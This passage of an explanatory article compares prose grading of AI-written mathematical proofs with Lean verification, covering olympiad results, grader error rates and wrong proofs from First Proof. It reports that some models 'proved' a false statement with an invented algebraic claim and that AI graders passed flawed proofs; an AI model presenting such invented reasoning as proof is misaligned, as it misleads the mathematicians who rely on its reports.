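Mathematical experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs. They gave full credit for five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition, the model solved 11 of 12 problems completely and scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. It also reached gold-medal level on the 2024 Chinese olympiad, solving four problems and earning partial credit for a fifth.

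Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 gradings, and that the model usually identified real faults in its work on the problems it did not fully solve. The grader therefore seems to have been reliable at this level. However, DeepSeek arranged the marking itself. All three contests were also over well before the paper appeared, so the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

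Two other companies had already reached this level in ordinary language. In July 2025 a general-purpose OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points at the olympiad, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Google DeepMind's Deep Think also achieved a gold-medal score, a year after AlphaProof reached silver using Lean. Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems in 2025, so these results don't show that prose had overtaken formal proof.

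OpenAI has been less specific than DeepSeek about its training. In February 2026 it said it was training a model mainly to be more rigorous, so that it could work for many hours and stay confident in its conclusions, but it did not explain how it judged rigor. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) gives more detail about how Nvidia trained its Nemotron model for olympiad problems. In the single-model tests, the model grades each of its proofs 64 times and accepts a proof only if at least 60 gradings are usable and every usable grading gives full marks. Its developers don't count an accepted proof as a solution until a separate jury of models also gives it full credit.

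### The case for grading prose

A prose grader uses the problem as a mathematician wrote it. Nobody has to translate it into a formal language, so errors such as the one about subtraction of natural numbers can't arise. A model may still prove something other than what the problem asks. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate check for this before the grading step.

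The grader also doesn't need a formal library. Barkallah and colleagues argue that these libraries cannot express much of modern research, and that formalizing a result can take experms months or years even with AI. Anthropic's 11-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem weakens the point about time, but few mathematicians have Anthropic's computing budget. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that their grader of prose proofs, working with an AI system that writes proofs, helped settle three open conjectures in relative Langlands duality, a subject that connects number theory with geometry and would probably need many new Lean definitions. Human experts confirmed the proofs.

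The finished argument is also in a form mathematicians can learn from. A model rewarded for clear prose would be unlikely to produce 17.5 million lines that nobody can read. Many arguments outside mathematics have premises, conclusions and chains of reasoning, but no formal language covers them. Barkallah and colleagues expect their method to be useful in the empirical sciences, although they have tested it only on mathematics.

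### What graders miss

The errors that matter can be small. Barkallah and colleagues give an example from a solution to problem 6 of the 2024 olympiad. The solution first shows that a certain set cannot contain both a number *d* and its negative. It later uses this claim in a lemma as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. If the two claims are pages apart, a grader can easily miss the difference.

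To make such errors easier to see, their method has a model rewrite the proof as a series of short modules. Each module states its premises and conclusion in ordinary language and gives a proof. The model then checks one module at a time, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct, much as a prover can work on a single Lean lemma. In the olympiad example, this puts the earlier claim next to its misuse. Unlike Lean, the model can misjudge a module, and it can also change the meaning of the proof while rewriting it.

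They tested graders on two sets of research-level mathematics. The first contains 100 papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight attempts, with or without the rewriting.

The second set comes from *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), part of a project that tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. It contains 16 AI-written proofs, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of these errors when it read the proofs as written and 66% after rewriting them. About a quarter of the errors it reported did not match any the referees had found. Reading the original proofs repeatedly helped it find hardly any more errors. This is consistent with a model missing the same errors each time, but a sample of only 24 errors is weak evidence.

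Nie and colleagues measured how many invalid proofs a grader can reject if it may wrongly reject at most 5% of the valid ones, which is closer to what a mathematician with many AI proofs to check needs to know. They deliberately used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. On research problems from First Proof, GPT-5 mini rejected only 43% of the invalid proofs when they counted its votes over repeated gradings. They raised this to 60% by having the model first propose possible errors in the whole proof and its parts, then examine each one separately. DeepSeek's meta-verifier relies on the same idea, that it is easier to judge a named error than to find one.

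The consequences depend on how rare valid proofs are. If *p* is the share of valid proofs, *c* the share of invalid ones that the grader catches and *f* the share of valid ones it wrongly rejects, experts have to read

$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{p\,(1-f)}$$

proofs for every valid one that gets through. With *c* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.05, this is about 1.4 when half of the proofs are valid, as might happen with contest problems. When one proof in a hundred is valid, it is about 43. So a grader that works well on solved problems can be nearly useless as a final judge on unsolved ones, even if its error rates stay the same. They probably get worse, because the errors are harder to find.

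Models can pass flawed proofs even when given a reference solution. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive models a correct proof and a marking guide for each olympiad problem. Human graders had failed about 15% of the proofs that all three models passed.

AI judges can also accept proofs of false statements, which matters especially for open conjectures because they may be false. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a university-level test that accidentally asked for a proof of a false statement. Some models "proved" it by claiming that every ideal in the algebra of polynomials in *x* and *y* consists of the multiples of a single polynomial, which is false for the ideal generated by *x* and *y*. Nearly every leading AI judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1. On another false statement, judges took marks off solutions that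 correctly gave a counterexample. Lean would have rejected the invented proofs and accepted a valid formal disproof.

None of these tests used GPT-6 Astra or models of its generation, so they may understate what the best graders can now do.

### Convincing proofs that were wrong

OpenAI published attempts at First Proof's first ten problems in February 2026. It initially believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after seeing the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The organizers already had a solution to this problem, and the mistake could have lasted longer if they hadn't.

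The first round also showed how much work such proofs create. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved about eight of the ten problems but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. The models would cite a known theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Terence Tao tells Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that readers can no longer rely on bad writing as a sign of bad mathematics, because AI proofs "will always look convincing".

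Nie and colleagues ran their grader on 11 OpenAI preprints and report that, in every one, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed. These mistakes don't necessarily make the papers' main results false.

Systems that write proofs in prose have improved quickly, though. In October 2026, about 30 experts graded five systems on ten new research problems without knowing which system had written each solution. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven with one query per problem, and that ProofCouncil, software that coordinates several models and checks their work, solved nine. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and Astra alone cost $36. Because ProofCouncil also uses a stronger version of Astra, the two extra solutions may not come from the checking alone.

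The organizers gave negative marks for wrong proofs to encourage systems to submit nothing when unsure. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Honest self-assessment, which DeepSeek's formula rewards, spared the referees some bad proofs, but they still received two.

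### Prose for the search, Lean for the check

Systems that reason in prose and check in Lean can use each method where it is stronger. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did better when it planned in prose first. AlphaProof Nexus, which used a Gemini model to draft proofs, solved Erdős problems that AlphaProof's tree search alone could not. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of prose, since Nexus's general model could also revise its proofs, but both suggest that general reasoning supplies ideas that formal search misses.

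Lean's contribution is harder to measure, because none of these experiments replaced Lean with a prose grader and counted the false proofs the grader accepted. Tao thinks making models write in a formal language would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs.

A prose grader can pass a wrong proof, while Lean mostly errs by rejecting a valid argument whose code is faulty or unfinished. It therefore makes sense to run the grader first, since it uses fewer resources. If one proof in a hundred is valid, a filter like the one Nie and colleagues built would leave about 43 proofs to formalize for each valid one, instead of 100, but would also reject one valid proof in twenty. Lean would then reject every wrong proof among those 43, provided the formal statement is right and the checker is sound.

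The largest results of 2026 mostly followed this order. Alpöge and Claude seem to have found their main ideas in prose before Lean checked the details, and OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts with Lean proofs for only some of the results. Nexus is an exception because it drafts in Lean from the start. That may suit problems like Erdős's, which are short to state and use definitions that mostly exist in Lean already.

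People still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem, whichever order the system follows. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math*, four days after OpenAI's October release, that nobody had yet made this comparison for the results with Lean proofs.
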